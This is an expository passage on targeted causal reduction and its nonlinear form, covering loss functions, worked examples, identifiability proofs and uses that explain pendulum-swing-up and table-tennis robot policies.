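These definitions allow one to check a proposed summary, but they don't say how to find one. An exact transformation may also not exist, or there may be many. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, therefore fix the outcome $Y$ in advance and learn a cause $Z$ that explains it as consistently as possible. They call the method targeted causal reduction (TCR). Its high-level model is always the same simple one:

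$$\begin{aligned} Z &:= W_1 + \omega(i) \\ Y &:= \alpha Z + \beta + W_0 \end{aligned}$$

Here $W_0$ and $W_1$ are independent Gaussian noise terms, $\alpha$ is the effect of one unit of $Z$ on the outcome, and $\beta$ is a constant. An intervention can shift $Z$ but not $Y$, so any effect on the outcome has to go through $Z$. In the original, linear form of TCR, both maps are weighted sums:

$$Z = \sum_k \tau_k X_k \qquad\qquad \omega(i) = \sum_k \omega_k\, i_k$$

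where $X_k$ is a low-level variable and $i_k$ is the shift added to it. As in constructive abstraction, the variables that make up $Z$ must be separate from those that make up $Y$.

Training adjusts the weights, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the noise distributions to minimize the consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{P}^{(i)}(Y,Z)\ \big\|\ P_H^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

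The distribution $\hat{P}^{(i)}$ comes from running the detailed model with the intervention $i$ and then applying $\tau$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\hat{P}^{(i)}$ is from the distribution the high-level model predicts, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The loss averages this divergence over randomly drawn interventions, whereas some earlier proposals used the worst case. A reduction can therefore have a low loss and still be wrong about a rare intervention.

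Kekić and colleagues show that the loss is the sum of two parts. The first measures whether each intervention moves $Z$ by $\omega(i)$. The second measures whether $Y$ depends on $Z$ in the same way under every intervention, which distinguishes causes from variables that only predict $Y$. For example, suppose $Z$ were the joint angle at step 120 in the padded table tennis records. A push at step 118 would change $Z$ but not the return, so the relationship between $Z$ and $Y$ would differ between pushed and ordinary episodes, and the loss would increase.

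A physics simulation supports this reasoning. Kekić and colleagues modeled a ball that starts on the left of a track with two dips and comes to rest in one of them because of friction. They intervened by adding small random amounts to the ball's velocity at each time step. The learned weights emphasized the period when the ball either crosses the hump between the dips or fails to, even though its position shortly before the end best predicts where it stops.

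### The Gaussian approximation

The divergence between two arbitrary distributions is hard to estimate from samples. Kekić and colleagues therefore treat the simulated distribution as a Gaussian with the same means, variances and covariance. The divergence then has a simple formula. For a single variable with mean $\hat{m}$ and variance $\hat{s}^2$ in the simulation, and mean $m$ and variance $s^2$ in the high-level model, it is

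$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(m-\hat{m})^2}{s^2} + \frac{\hat{s}^2}{s^2} - \ln\frac{\hat{s}^2}{s^2} - 1\right]$$

If the variances agree but the predicted mean is off by one standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5. If the means agree but the simulated variance is twice the predicted one, it is about 0.15.

The approximation does not capture the shape of the distribution. Suppose half of all episodes have a return of 0 and the other half a return of 1. The mean and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, and a bell curve with these values gets a perfect score, although its most likely return never occurs. Robot tasks can have this problem because hits and misses can produce two separate clusters of returns. The ball on the track also always ends up in one of two places, but the learned weights were still sensible there. The omission becomes more serious with more flexible maps, so the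 nonlinear form of TCR adds a term to the loss.

### Collecting data by shifting a robot's actions

A robot episode fits this scheme directly. The states and actions make up $Z$, the rewards add up to $Y$, and the interventions are the random shifts $\delta A_t$ that Kekić and colleagues add to the policy's actions. For the table tennis arm, they proceeded as follows:

1. Draw a random shift for every action of an episode.
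2. Run 100 episodes with exactly these shifts, but with new random noise each time.
3. Record the states, the actions and the return of each episode.
4. Repeat this with new shifts until there are 100,000 sets.
5. Fit the high-level model and the two maps by gradient descent on the loss.

The repetitions in step 2 are necessary because the loss compares means and variances separately for each set of shifts. They add up to ten million episodes, which took about 3,400 hours of processor time to simulate. At ten seconds per stroke, a real arm would need more than three years.

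In return, users of TCR don't have to draw a causal graph, as they would for Wang and colleagues' method. The simulator already contains the causal relationships, so TCR only has to shift variables and observe the results.

Shifts also suit this purpose better than fixed values. Fixing every action would remove the policy's responses, so later interventions would hide part of the effect of earlier ones. With shifts, the outcome combines all the effects, and the fitting procedure can separate them.

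### An example with two actions

A policy that takes only two actions is enough to show how the maps differ. Suppose that

$$\begin{aligned} A_0 &:= U_0 + i_0 \\ A_1 &:= 0.5\,A_0 + U_1 + i_1 \\ Y &:= 2A_0 + 4A_1 + U_Y \end{aligned}$$

where $i_0$ and $i_1$ are the shifts, and the three noise terms are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 0.5 represents the closed loop: $A_0$ changes the robot's state, and the policy responds to the new state with a different $A_1$.

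The tau weights are 2 and 4, the coefficients of the actions in the outcome equation, so $Z = 2A_0 + 4A_1$. The high-level model then has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

To find the omega weights, we raise each action by one unit and measure how much $Z$ changes. Raising $i_0$ by 1 raises $A_0$ by 1, which adds 2 to $Z$. It also raises $A_1$ by 0.5, which adds another 2, for a total of 4. Raising $i_1$ by 1 affects only $A_1$ and also adds 4. The omega weights are therefore both 4.

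We can check that the two routes agree for a particular intervention, such as $i_0 = 1$ and $i_1 = -0.5$:

- **Intervene, then summarize.** The actions become $A_0 = U_0 + 1$ and $A_1 = 0.5(U_0 + 1) + U_1 - 0.5 = 0.5U_0 + U_1$. Applying tau gives $Z = 4U_0 + 4U_1 + 2$, which has mean 2 and variance 32.
- **Summarize, then intervene.** Without shifts, $Z = 4U_0 + 4U_1$, which has mean 0 and variance 32. The omega map translates the intervention into a shift of $4 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot (-0.5) = 2$, so $Z$ again has mean 2 and variance 32.

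In both cases $Y = Z + U_Y$, so the joint distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ is the same too. The two expressions for $Z$ even agree for every value of the noise. This resolves Beckers and Halpern's worry about convenient distributions, at least for this example. Kekić and colleagues prove that the same holds for a broad class of linear Gaussian models.

Other summaries fail the test. If tau gave both actions a weight of 4, raising $i_0$ by 1 would raise $Z$ by 6, but raising $i_1$ by 1 would raise it by only 4. Both changes raise $Y$ by 4, so, as in the cholesterol problem, no single value of $\alpha$ could be right for both.

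When the outcome depends directly on the low-level variables, as it does here, a general formula gives the omega weights. Let $M$ be the matrix of direct effects among these variables, with the effect of variable $k$ on variable $j$ in row $j$ and column $k$. Then

$$\omega = (I - M)^{-\top}\,\tau = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

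where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up all the paths by which a push can travel from one variable to another.

### How to read the two maps

| | $A_0$ | $A_1$ | What the weights are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau | 2 | 4 | Judging a recorded episode |
| Omega | 4 | 4 | Predicting the effect of a push |

Mixing up the maps leads to mistakes. Someone who used the tau weights to decide where to intervene would expect a push on $A_1$ to be twice as effective as a push on $A_0$, when they are equally effective. Judging a recording with the omega weights would count some effects twice. If both actions are one unit above average, $Z$ is 6 above average, but the omega weights add up to 8 because they include the effect of $A_0$ on $A_1$, which the recorded $A_1$ already contains.

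The maps can differ even more if the policy corrects disturbances. Suppose the factor 0.5 were −0.5, so that the policy reduced $A_1$ whenever $A_0$ was too large. The tau weights would still be 2 and 4. But a unit push on $A_0$ would now add 2 to $Z$ directly and subtract 2 through $A_1$, so the omega weights would be 0 and 4. No push on $A_0$, however large, would change the average return, even though $A_0$ has a weight of 2 in the tau map.

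The maps may also weight time steps differently. Kekić and colleagues give the example of a chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each variable passes on its full value. The tau weights are 0, 0 and 1, because $X_3$ carries everything that reaches $Y$. The omega weights are 1, 1 and 1, because a push anywhere along the chain has the same effect on $Y$. If each link passed on only part of the value, earlier variables would have smaller omega weights. The robot's earlier actions may therefore have affected the outcome even when the tau map is concentrated just before contact.

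For robots, the tau map covers both states and actions, while the omega map covers only actions, because only actions receive shifts. The tau map can sometimes fit the data equally well with weight on an action or on the state that results from it.

### How large the shifts should be

The exact solution in the two-action example is the same for small and large shifts, but it is harder to find when the shifts are small. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, their effect on $Z$ has a standard deviation of about 0.57. Averaging over 100 episodes leaves random variation of about the same size. With shifts ten times smaller, the variation would be ten times larger than the effect. Collecting many sets of shifts helps, but requires more and more episodes. In tests on artificial causal models, Kekić and colleagues confirmed that the correct maps became harder to recover as the shifts shrank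 relative to the noise.

Large shifts push a robot into situations it would never reach by itself, so the explanation describes how the policy responds to disturbances instead of how it ordinarily behaves. Kekić and colleagues measured the average return for shifts of increasing size and chose the size at which performance began to drop significantly. This is a reasonable compromise, but it is a judgment, and another choice could give different maps when the models match only approximately.

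The shifts at different time steps are independent, so a steady push in one direction will almost never occur by chance, as with StateMask's random actions. This is harmless in a linear system because the effects add up. In the two-action example, we can predict from the separate effects that pushing both actions by 1 raises $Z$ by 8. In a real arm, a sustained push may have effects that no combination of small separate pushes would reveal.

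### What a single cause leaves out

Reducing an episode to one number loses information about why it went badly. A late swing and a difficult ball may lower $Z$ by the same amount, and an easy ball can offset a bad swing. Separating these cases requires looking at how much each variable contributed to $Z$, which is possible because $Z$ is a sum.

The omega map causes a more fundamental loss because it depends on the shift but not on the situation. If extra pressure in one muscle helps with balls on the left and harms equally with balls on the right, the effects can cancel out, as they can for StateMask, and the high-level model will then show no effect from the extra pressure. Fitting a separate model for each side would reveal the difference, but someone would first have to suspect that the side matters.

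TCR can also learn several causes. In one experiment, Kekić and colleagues simulated four different masses connected by springs and moving freely in a plane. The outcome was the speed of their center of mass along a diagonal. When set to learn two causes, TCR found the center of mass's horizontal and vertical motion, which are independent of each other. Each mass's omega weight was proportional to its mass, as physics predicts, since the same change in velocity gives a heavier object more momentum. Without two additional terms in the loss, the causes partly overlapped.

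A robot's behavior may not separate so well. In TCR, the causes must be independent, and pushing one must not affect another. The two-action example can't have separate causes for $A_0$ and $A_1$, because $A_0$ influences $A_1$. In a closed control loop, nearly every action influences later ones, so an exact division into early and late causes will usually be impossible. Kekić and colleagues use a single cause for their robot policies.

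### Starting from known variables or a known property

TCR finds its high-level variable automatically, and people then have to work out what the variable means. Other methods start with variables that people already understand. Kekić and colleagues contrast TCR with work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues on language models, in which researchers already have a high-level causal structure and either compare the network with it or train the network to match it. An engineer using this approach on the table tennis arm might propose that success depends on the height of the racket at contact, then test whether interventions on the arm affect the return only through that height. The explanation would be easy to understand if it passed the test, but otherwise the engineer would have to think of another variable.

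Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a property that the system should or should not have. In their main example, an electric taxi has to carry a passenger across a grid without running out of battery. Even a grid of three by three squares has 93 states, since the position, the battery level and the passenger's status can all vary. The method reduces them as follows:

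1. Calculate the lowest achievable probability of running out of battery from each state.
2. Select the states where this probability is particularly high or low.
3. Search for causes, which are minimal combinations of conditions that guarantee membership in the selected set. A condition could be that the battery level is at least 1.
4. Merge all states that satisfy the same causes.

Whether there is a passenger turns out to be irrelevant to the battery, so the method merges states that differ only in this respect.

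Here, "cause" means conditions that are logically sufficient for a result, whereas in TCR it means a variable that someone can change. These conditions have the advantage of specifying particular values, such as a minimum battery level, which a linear tau map can't do.

Merged states may behave slightly differently, so the smaller model needs a rule for combining their probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.1 from one of two merged states and never from the other. The smaller model can use the average, 0.05, but its results may then be too high or too low. Or it can keep the whole range from 0 to 0.1. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the upper and lower limits computed from this range always contain the correct probability for the original model. TCR has no such guarantee when its match is only approximate.

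On several standard test problems, the smaller models were good enough to find nearly optimal policies, and the causes often carried over to larger versions of the same problem. But the method has to analyze the complete original model first, and Schmidt and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours to compute the causes. Their test problems had between about ten thousand and a million states, while dividing each of the table tennis arm's 22 state variables into just ten levels would give $10^{22}$ states. The calculation also assumes the best possible policy, so it identifies situations that are dangerous for any controller. To explain an existing controller, one would first have to build its decisions into the model, so that each state has only one available action.

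## How can a causal reduction learn which values help?

A linear tau map gives each variable one weight per time step, so it can't show that a joint angle of 0.5 is better than the angles on either side. To address this, Kekić and colleagues developed nTCR, a nonlinear form of TCR that learns a curve instead of a single weight. They released it in July 2025 and presented it in April 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. nTCR changes only the tau and omega maps. In the high-level model, interventions still shift one cause $Z$, and the return is still $\alpha Z$ plus a constant and noise.

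### A curve for every variable and time step

To build a curve, Kekić and colleagues place a row of bell-shaped bumps along the variable's range of values and learn a weight for each bump. If $X_t^j$ is the value of variable $j$ at time step $t$, the tau map is

$$\tau(X) = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X_t^j-\mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_{j,k}$ is the center of bump $k$ and $\sigma_j$ is the width of the bumps. (The paper's main formula omits the index $k$, but its appendix describes many bumps for each variable and time step.) The centers are evenly spaced between the variable's lowest and highest values across all episodes. Training changes only the weights, so $Z$ is still a weighted sum, but of bump heights instead of raw measurements.

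In the two-angle task, for example, the best value of the angle $x_2$ is 0.5. Suppose the map has three bumps for this angle, centered at −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each with a width of 0.5, and with weights of −1, 1 and −1. At an angle of 1.5, the third bump has its full height of 1, the second has a height of $\exp(-1^2/0.5) = 0.135$, and the first is practically 0. The angle therefore contributes $0.135 - 1 = -0.865$ to $Z$.

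| Angle | Bump at −0.5 | Bump at 0.5 | Bump at 1.5 | Contribution to $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.000 | −0.865 |
| 0.5 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.729 |
| 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.607 | 0.607 | −0.011 |
| 1.5 | 0.000 | 0.135 | 1 | −0.865 |
| 3.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.011 | −0.011 |

The curve peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides, as it should. At an angle of 3, however, the return is much worse than at 1.5, yet the contribution is almost 0 because there is no bump nearby.

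Kekić and colleagues draw the curves for each variable side by side as a heat map, with time from left to right, the variable's values from bottom to top, and color showing the contribution to $Z$. An engineer can look up which joint angles raise $Z$ at step 90 and which lower it. The omega map has the same form, with bumps along the possible sizes of each shift, so it can represent a push that helps when small and hurts when large.

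In these pictures, a color near zero can mean that a value is neutral or that the variable never had that value at that time step. In the second case, the data don't affect the weights, and weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks weights, keeps them near zero. The zero level is also partly arbitrary, because adding 1 to the whole curve for a joint angle at step 90 and subtracting 1 from the whole curve for the ball's height leaves $Z$ unchanged. The safest comparison is therefore between different values of one variable at one time step.

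The number and width of the bumps limit how much detail a curve can have. For a simulated pendulum, Kekić and colleagues used 128 bumps per variable and time step, each with a width of one sixteenth of the variable's range. For the table tennis arm, limited memory restricted them to 32, and they made each one narrower relative to the range to avoid blurring the curve. With 30 variables and 150 time steps, the tau map still has 144,000 weights, compared with 4,500 in a linear one.

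### Why a flexible map needs a penalty

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any high-level algorithm if the maps between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A successful match then provides no information about the network. nTCR leaves less freedom because its outcome is fixed and its high-level model is very simple. However, its consistency loss compares only means, variances and covariances, so a flexible tau map can match these while giving $Z$ a strange distribution.

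A model with one variable shows how this can happen:

$$\begin{aligned} X &:= U + i \\ Y &:= X + U_Y \end{aligned}$$

Both noise terms are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct cause is $Z = X$, which gives a loss of zero. Suppose instead that the tau map rounds $X$ to the nearest whole number. This is wrong, since it treats 0.6 and 1.4 as the same value and 1.4 and 1.6 as different. But the rounding errors average out over the noise, so for any shift, the mean of the rounded cause is within about a billionth of the mean of $X$. The variance is 1.083 instead of 1, but it is practically the same for every shift, so the high-level model can match it too.

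The only remaining sign of the error is in the relationship between $Z$ and $Y$. A shift that raises the mean of $Z$ by 1 also raises the mean of $Y$ by 1. But among samples with the same shift, a $Z$ that is higher by 1 goes with a $Y$ that is higher by only 0.92. If the shifts have a variance of 10, this mismatch produces a loss of about 0.0027. If they have a variance of 0.1, the loss is only about 0.00025, so training favors the correct map only very weakly.

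The missing part of the comparison has a precise form. Let $p$ be the simulated distribution, $q$ the normal distribution in the high-level model, and $G(p)$ the normal distribution with the same means, variances and covariances as $p$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,G(p)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(G(p)\,\|\,q\big)$$

Linear TCR minimizes only the last term. The term before it measures how far $p$ is from normal, but it depends on the entropy of $p$, which is hard to estimate from samples. Kekić and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the cause alone:

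$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\int \big|F_i(x) - \Phi(x)\big|\,dx\right]$$

For each set of shifts, they rescale $Z$ to have mean 0 and variance 1. $F_i(x)$ is then the share of samples below $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the same share for a standard normal distribution. The integral is the area between the two curves, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance. It equals the average distance the samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The total loss is the consistency loss plus this penalty multiplied by 1 for artificial models and by 10 for the pendulum.

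In the rounding example, the penalty is zero for $Z = X$ and about 0.24 for the rounded cause, whatever the size of the shifts. The penalty therefore matters most when the shifts are small, because the consistency loss then barely distinguishes the two maps.

An experiment by Kekić and colleagues fits this pattern. They trained nTCR with and without the penalty on ten random models with three variables each, keeping the noise the same and setting the variance of the shifts to 0.1, 1 or 10. With a variance of 0.1, the penalty substantially improved the recovery of both maps, but with larger shifts it made little difference. They also examined one cause learned without the penalty in the small-shift setting and found that its distribution had several peaks.

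The penalty can also exclude a good explanation. If an arm either hits or misses the ball, the most natural cause might have two clusters of values, one for each outcome. The penalty pushes the distribution of $Z$ towards a single peak, and the high-level noise must account for the remaining difference. Kekić and colleagues acknowledge that some applications may require dropping the normal, linear high-level model, though this would make the results harder to interpret.

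### When only one answer is possible

If several different tau maps fitted the data equally well, a heat map would show only one of many possible explanations. Kekić and colleagues prove that an exact reduction, if there is one, is unique up to a change of scale and an added constant. The proof requires the following conditions:

1. Each low-level variable equals a function of its causes plus noise, and the shifts add to it. The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards.
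2. The noise in the states and actions has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero.
3. The effect $\alpha$ of the cause on the outcome is not zero.
4. The high-level model matches the low-level one exactly for every possible combination of shifts, where the shifts affect every variable that can be part of $Z$ and range over all real numbers.

The Fourier transform splits a function into waves of different frequencies. Normally distributed noise meets the second condition, but noise spread evenly over an interval of length 1 does not. A ripple that repeats every unit averages to zero over such an interval, wherever the interval starts, so adding it to the tau map would not change the mean of $Z$ under any shift.

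The proof has four steps:

1. Take two exact reductions and scale them so that they have the same $\alpha$. Both must give the correct mean of $Y$ for every shift, so both give the same mean of $Z$, apart from a constant that one can subtract. Their difference $\delta$ then has mean zero under every shift.
2. Because the noise and the shifts add up, the variables depend only on their sum. We can write $X = g(U + i)$ for some invertible function $g$.
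3. Let $h(u) = \delta(g(u))$ be the difference expressed in terms of this sum, and let $p$ be the density of the noise. Then, for every $i$,

$$\int p(u-i)\,h(u)\,du = 0$$

4. This integral is a convolution, meaning that it blurs $h$ with the distribution of the noise. A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a multiplication. At every frequency, the transform of $h$ times a nonzero number must therefore be zero, so $h$ is zero and the two maps are the same.

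The proof uses only means, so a consistency loss of exactly zero for every shift would also guarantee uniqueness, without the normality penalty. But the rounding example shows that this guarantee can mean little in practice. Rounding adds a ripple that repeats every unit, and the Fourier transform of the normal distribution at that frequency is about $3 \times 10^{-9}$. The theorem rules out the rounded map because this value isn't zero, but no realistic number of episodes could measure such a small effect on the mean.

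A separate theorem describes a family of models for which an exact nonlinear reduction exists. Here is a small example with two actions:

$$\begin{aligned} A_0 &:= U_0 + i_0 \\ A_1 &:= A_0^2 + U_1 + i_1 \\ Y &:= 2A_0 + 4\,(A_1 - A_0^2) + U_Y \end{aligned}$$

The tau map is $Z = 2A_0 + 4A_1 - 4A_0^2$, which is nonlinear. Substituting the equations for the actions gives $Z = 2(U_0 + i_0) + 4(U_1 + i_1)$. If the noise is normal, $Z$ is normal too, and an intervention shifts it by exactly $2i_0 + 4i_1$. More generally, if $f(X)$ is the part of each variable that its causes determine and $b$ contains the effects on the outcome, the maps are

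$$\tau(X) = b^\top\big(X - f(X)\big) \qquad\qquad \omega(i) = b^\top i$$

This family is convenient for testing an algorithm, but it is unusual because the outcome responds to $A_1$ only through its difference from $A_0^2$, the value we would expect given $A_0$. In table tennis, by contrast, the return depends on where the racket is, whether or not its position was predictable. Kekić and colleagues don't claim that this family includes every model with an exact reduction, and they leave more general guarantees to future work.

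They used the family to create ten random models, each with nine variables that could affect the outcome. For each model, they drew ten million sets of shifts and simulated 1,024 samples per set. The shifts had the same variance as the noise and affected all nine variables. After about 48 hours of training per model, the consistency loss was close to zero and both maps had converged to the known answer. (As printed, the measure of error can't exceed 0.01 with 10,000 samples, even for an unrelated map. The improvement during training is therefore better evidence than a low final value.)

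This test confirms the theory under favorable conditions. It used general neural networks as maps, not the curves that Kekić and colleagues used for the robot tasks. It also had 100 times as many sets of shifts as the table tennis data, for only nine variables instead of 4,500.

Other assumptions can help identify a learned abstraction. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) assumes that the low-level causal graph has low rank, which roughly means that a few hidden variables can carry its influences. The paper proves that these variables form a causal abstraction and gives identifiability results for them.

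### Shifts that leave gaps

The uniqueness theorem assumes unlimited data. For linear maps, Kekić and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that a finite number of different interventions is enough: as many independent sets of shifts as there are shifted variables, plus episodes without shifts. They found no equivalent result for nonlinear maps.

They conjecture instead that uniqueness fails if the shifts never fall within some range of values. Even if one map brings the consistency loss to zero, infinitely many others would too. They start with a function that is zero wherever shifts occur and nonzero somewhere else, then work backwards to a ripple that becomes this function when the noise blurs it. Adding this ripple to the tau map would not change the mean of $Z$ under any shift that occurs.

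This argument fails for normal noise. Blurring with a normal distribution produces an analytic function, whose values on one small interval determine it everywhere. If the blurred ripple is zero over a continuous range of shifts, it is zero for all shifts, and by the theorem the ripple must be zero. So the conjecture is false for normal noise, provided the shifts affect every variable. It may still be true for other kinds of noise. With Laplace noise, whose density has a sharp peak, one can work backwards to a suitable ripple, at least for the means.

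This restores uniqueness in theory but helps little in practice, because experiments use a finite number of shifts. Each set of shifts gives only a few equations for the mean and variance of $Z$ and its relationship with $Y$, while an unrestricted function can take any value at infinitely many points. *InfluenceField* (2026), a paper on learned models of how the world changes, makes a similar point about learning a system's variables from finitely many observed states. With two or more variables, a smooth map can leave every observed state and its surroundings unchanged but mix the variables everywhere else.

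Limiting the map to a fixed set of bumps reduces this freedom, but perhaps not enough. For the table tennis arm, Kekić and colleagues trained on 80% of their 100,000 sets of shifts, so they had 80,000 equations for the mean return and 144,000 unknown weights. Many of the weights belong to values that never occur, and the variances and covariances supply more equations, but the choice of bumps and the weight decay probably still influence parts of the picture.

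### States that nobody shifts

A more serious gap is that the theorem requires shifts of every variable in $Z$, while the robot experiments shift only actions. Kekić and colleagues proved in their earlier paper that even linear reductions can fail to be unique when some variables are not shifted. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, suppose that the shifts affect only $X_1$ and $X_2$. Then $Z = X_2$ and $Z = X_3$ both give zero loss, because every shift reaches the outcome through both variables. $X_3$ predicts the outcome better, but $X_2$ is easier to interpret as a cause because the experiment includes interventions on it. For a robot, $X_2$ could be a pressure command and $X_3$ the resulting joint angle.

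At least both variables in the chain do help to bring about the outcome. When a policy responds to a variable that nobody shifts, the tau map can even give that variable the wrong sign. Let $S$ measure how easy an incoming ball is to return, and let $A$ be the strength of the swing. Suppose that the policy swings harder at easy balls:

$$\begin{aligned} S &:= U_S \\ A &:= 0.5\,S + U_A + i \\ Y &:= A + S + U_Y \end{aligned}$$

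The noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. Two different causes satisfy the high-level model exactly:

| Cause | In terms of noise and shift | Outcome | Weight on $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = A + S$ | $1.5\,U_S + U_A + i$ | $Z + U_Y$ | 1 |
| $Z = A - 0.5\,S$ | $U_A + i$ | $Z + 1.5\,U_S + U_Y$ | −0.5 |

Under either choice, a shift of 1 raises both $Z$ and $Y$ by 1, and the remaining noise in $Y$ is independent of $Z$, so the consistency loss is zero for both. But the first map correctly shows that easy balls help, while the second seems to show that they hurt. The second map's cause is really the part of the swing that the ball doesn't explain, and the weight of −0.5 only removes the policy's response to the ball.

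Shifting $S$ would distinguish the two causes. Making the ball easier by 1 raises both the outcome and the first cause by 1.5 but leaves the second cause unchanged, so the second would no longer be consistent. For table tennis, one could shift $S$ by adjusting the ball gun or changing the launch in the simulator. Without such experiments, the curves for the ball reflect only natural variation, so an engineer should check them against other evidence before relying on them.

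The theorem's second condition is also doubtful for robots. It requires the noise to have a density over all the variables together, so every variable at every step needs some randomness of its own. When a ball is in free flight, its position at one step practically determines its position at the next, so the data can't show which of many neighboring time steps should have the weight.

### Combinations of variables

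The tau map adds up separate curves, one for each variable at each time step. It can therefore show that an early swing is good on average and that wide balls are difficult, but not that the arm should swing early only if the ball is wide.

To see why, let $e$ be 1 for an early swing and −1 for a late one, and let $b$ be 1 for a wide ball and −1 for a central one. Suppose the return is $e \cdot b$, so an early swing is right for wide balls and wrong for central ones. A sum of two curves, $f(e) + g(b)$, would have to satisfy four equations:

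$$\begin{aligned} f(1) + g(1) &= 1 & \qquad f(1) + g(-1) &= -1 \\ f(-1) + g(-1) &= 1 & \qquad f(-1) + g(1) &= -1 \end{aligned}$$

Adding the two equations on the left gives $f(1) + f(-1) + g(1) + g(-1) = 2$, but adding the two on the right gives −2 for the same sum. So no curves, however complex, can satisfy all four equations. If all four cases are equally common, the best additive fit is zero everywhere, and the heat maps for both variables would be blank.

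Bumps over pairs of variables could represent such combinations, but the map would need too many bumps. The table tennis arm has 4,500 values, one for each variable at each time step, and these form about ten million pairs. With a 32 by 32 grid of bumps for each pair, the map would need about ten billion weights. Restricting it to pairs within the same time step would still leave about 67 million weights. The neural networks in the synthetic test can represent combinations without listing them all, but nobody could read the result as a set of simple pictures.

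An engineer who suspects that a combination of state variables matters can turn it into a single variable before training. Kekić and colleagues did something similar for the pendulum, replacing its horizontal and vertical coordinates with its angle. For table tennis, one could add the distance between the racket and the ball, which depends on all the joint angles and the ball's position. A curve for that distance could show how close the racket should be to the ball at each moment, wherever the ball goes.

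## What did causal reduction reveal about a pendulum and a table tennis robot?

Kekić and colleagues applied nTCR to three policies in simulation. Policies A and B swing up a pendulum, and the third controls the table tennis arm. The researchers collected ten million episodes with random shifts for each policy.

| | Pendulum (each policy) | Table tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps used to train the policy | 1 million | 3 million |
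| Time steps in the ten million episodes | 2 billion | about 1 billion |
| Processor time to collect the episodes | about 150 core-hours | about 3,400 core-hours |
| Time to fit the maps on one graphics card | about 2 hours | about 5 hours |

Explaining the policies therefore took about 2,000 times as many time steps as training them for each pendulum policy, and over 300 times as many for the arm. Each map also describes only one trained network, so an engineer who retrains the policy has to collect new episodes to make new maps.

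### Policy A: a pendulum that does better in one direction

The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly. A policy has to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up momentum, and then balance it upright. The reward at each step is

$$R = -\big(\theta^2 + 0.1\,v^2 + 0.001\,A^2\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the upright position and $v$ the angular velocity, both just before the action, and $A$ is the torque. Positive angles are on the left, and positive torque pushes counterclockwise. A perfectly balanced pendulum earns 0 per step, while one that hangs straight down earns $-\pi^2$, or about −9.9.

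An episode lasts 200 steps. Kekić and colleagues shifted the torque only during the first 75 steps and counted only the rewards after that. The maps therefore relate the early part of an episode to the rewards in the later part, and a slow swing-up lowers the return only if it continues past step 75.

The task is symmetric because flipping the signs of the angle, velocity and torque leaves the physics and the reward unchanged. An ideal policy would therefore do equally well on both sides, but ordinary training doesn't force a network to treat them alike. The tau map for policy A showed two groups of trajectories with clearly different contributions. Pendulums that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise did better than those that started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise.

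To check this, Kekić and colleagues compared average returns for starting angles between 45 and 135 degrees on each side. Their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026), give an average of −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference of 2.37 is about 42 times its standard error, so chance can't explain it, even though the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the map. The starting angle is random, so a hidden common cause can't explain the difference either.

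The bias is real but small. It lowers reward by about as much as hanging straight down for a quarter of one time step. The averages don't show whether policy A is slightly slower in every episode from the left or much slower in a few of them. They also compare starting sides rather than swing directions, so they confirm that the policy does worse from the left without showing what it does differently.

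Kekić and colleagues also plotted the ten test episodes with the highest predicted returns, in which the pendulum swung clockwise from the right, and the ten with the lowest, in which it swung counterclockwise from the left. The plots help people read the map, but they are not a separate test of it, because the map produced the predictions.

An engineer could have found this bias without nTCR by grouping the episodes by starting angle and averaging the returns. The starting angle is an obvious choice when there are only three variables. A map becomes more useful when there are too many variables and time steps to guess which grouping to check.

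Because the task is symmetric, a program could also correct this bias without retraining the policy. Whenever the pendulum starts on the left, the program would flip the signs of the horizontal position and angular velocity inputs, leave the height unchanged, and flip the sign of the policy's output torque. Doing this throughout the episode would make the expected return from the left equal to that from the right. Most robot tasks don't have a symmetry that makes the correction this easy.

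### Policy B: a pendulum that falls over at the top

For policy B, the omega map was more informative. It showed that shifting the torque towards more negative values would raise the return, particularly near the end of the period with shifts.

The recorded trajectories suggest why. Policy B brings the pendulum to the top but does not reliably keep it there. The pendulum tips to the left, and the policy then applies positive torque, which pushes it further the way it is falling. The pendulum makes a full turn and comes back up on the other side. More negative torque at the top would have countered the fall.

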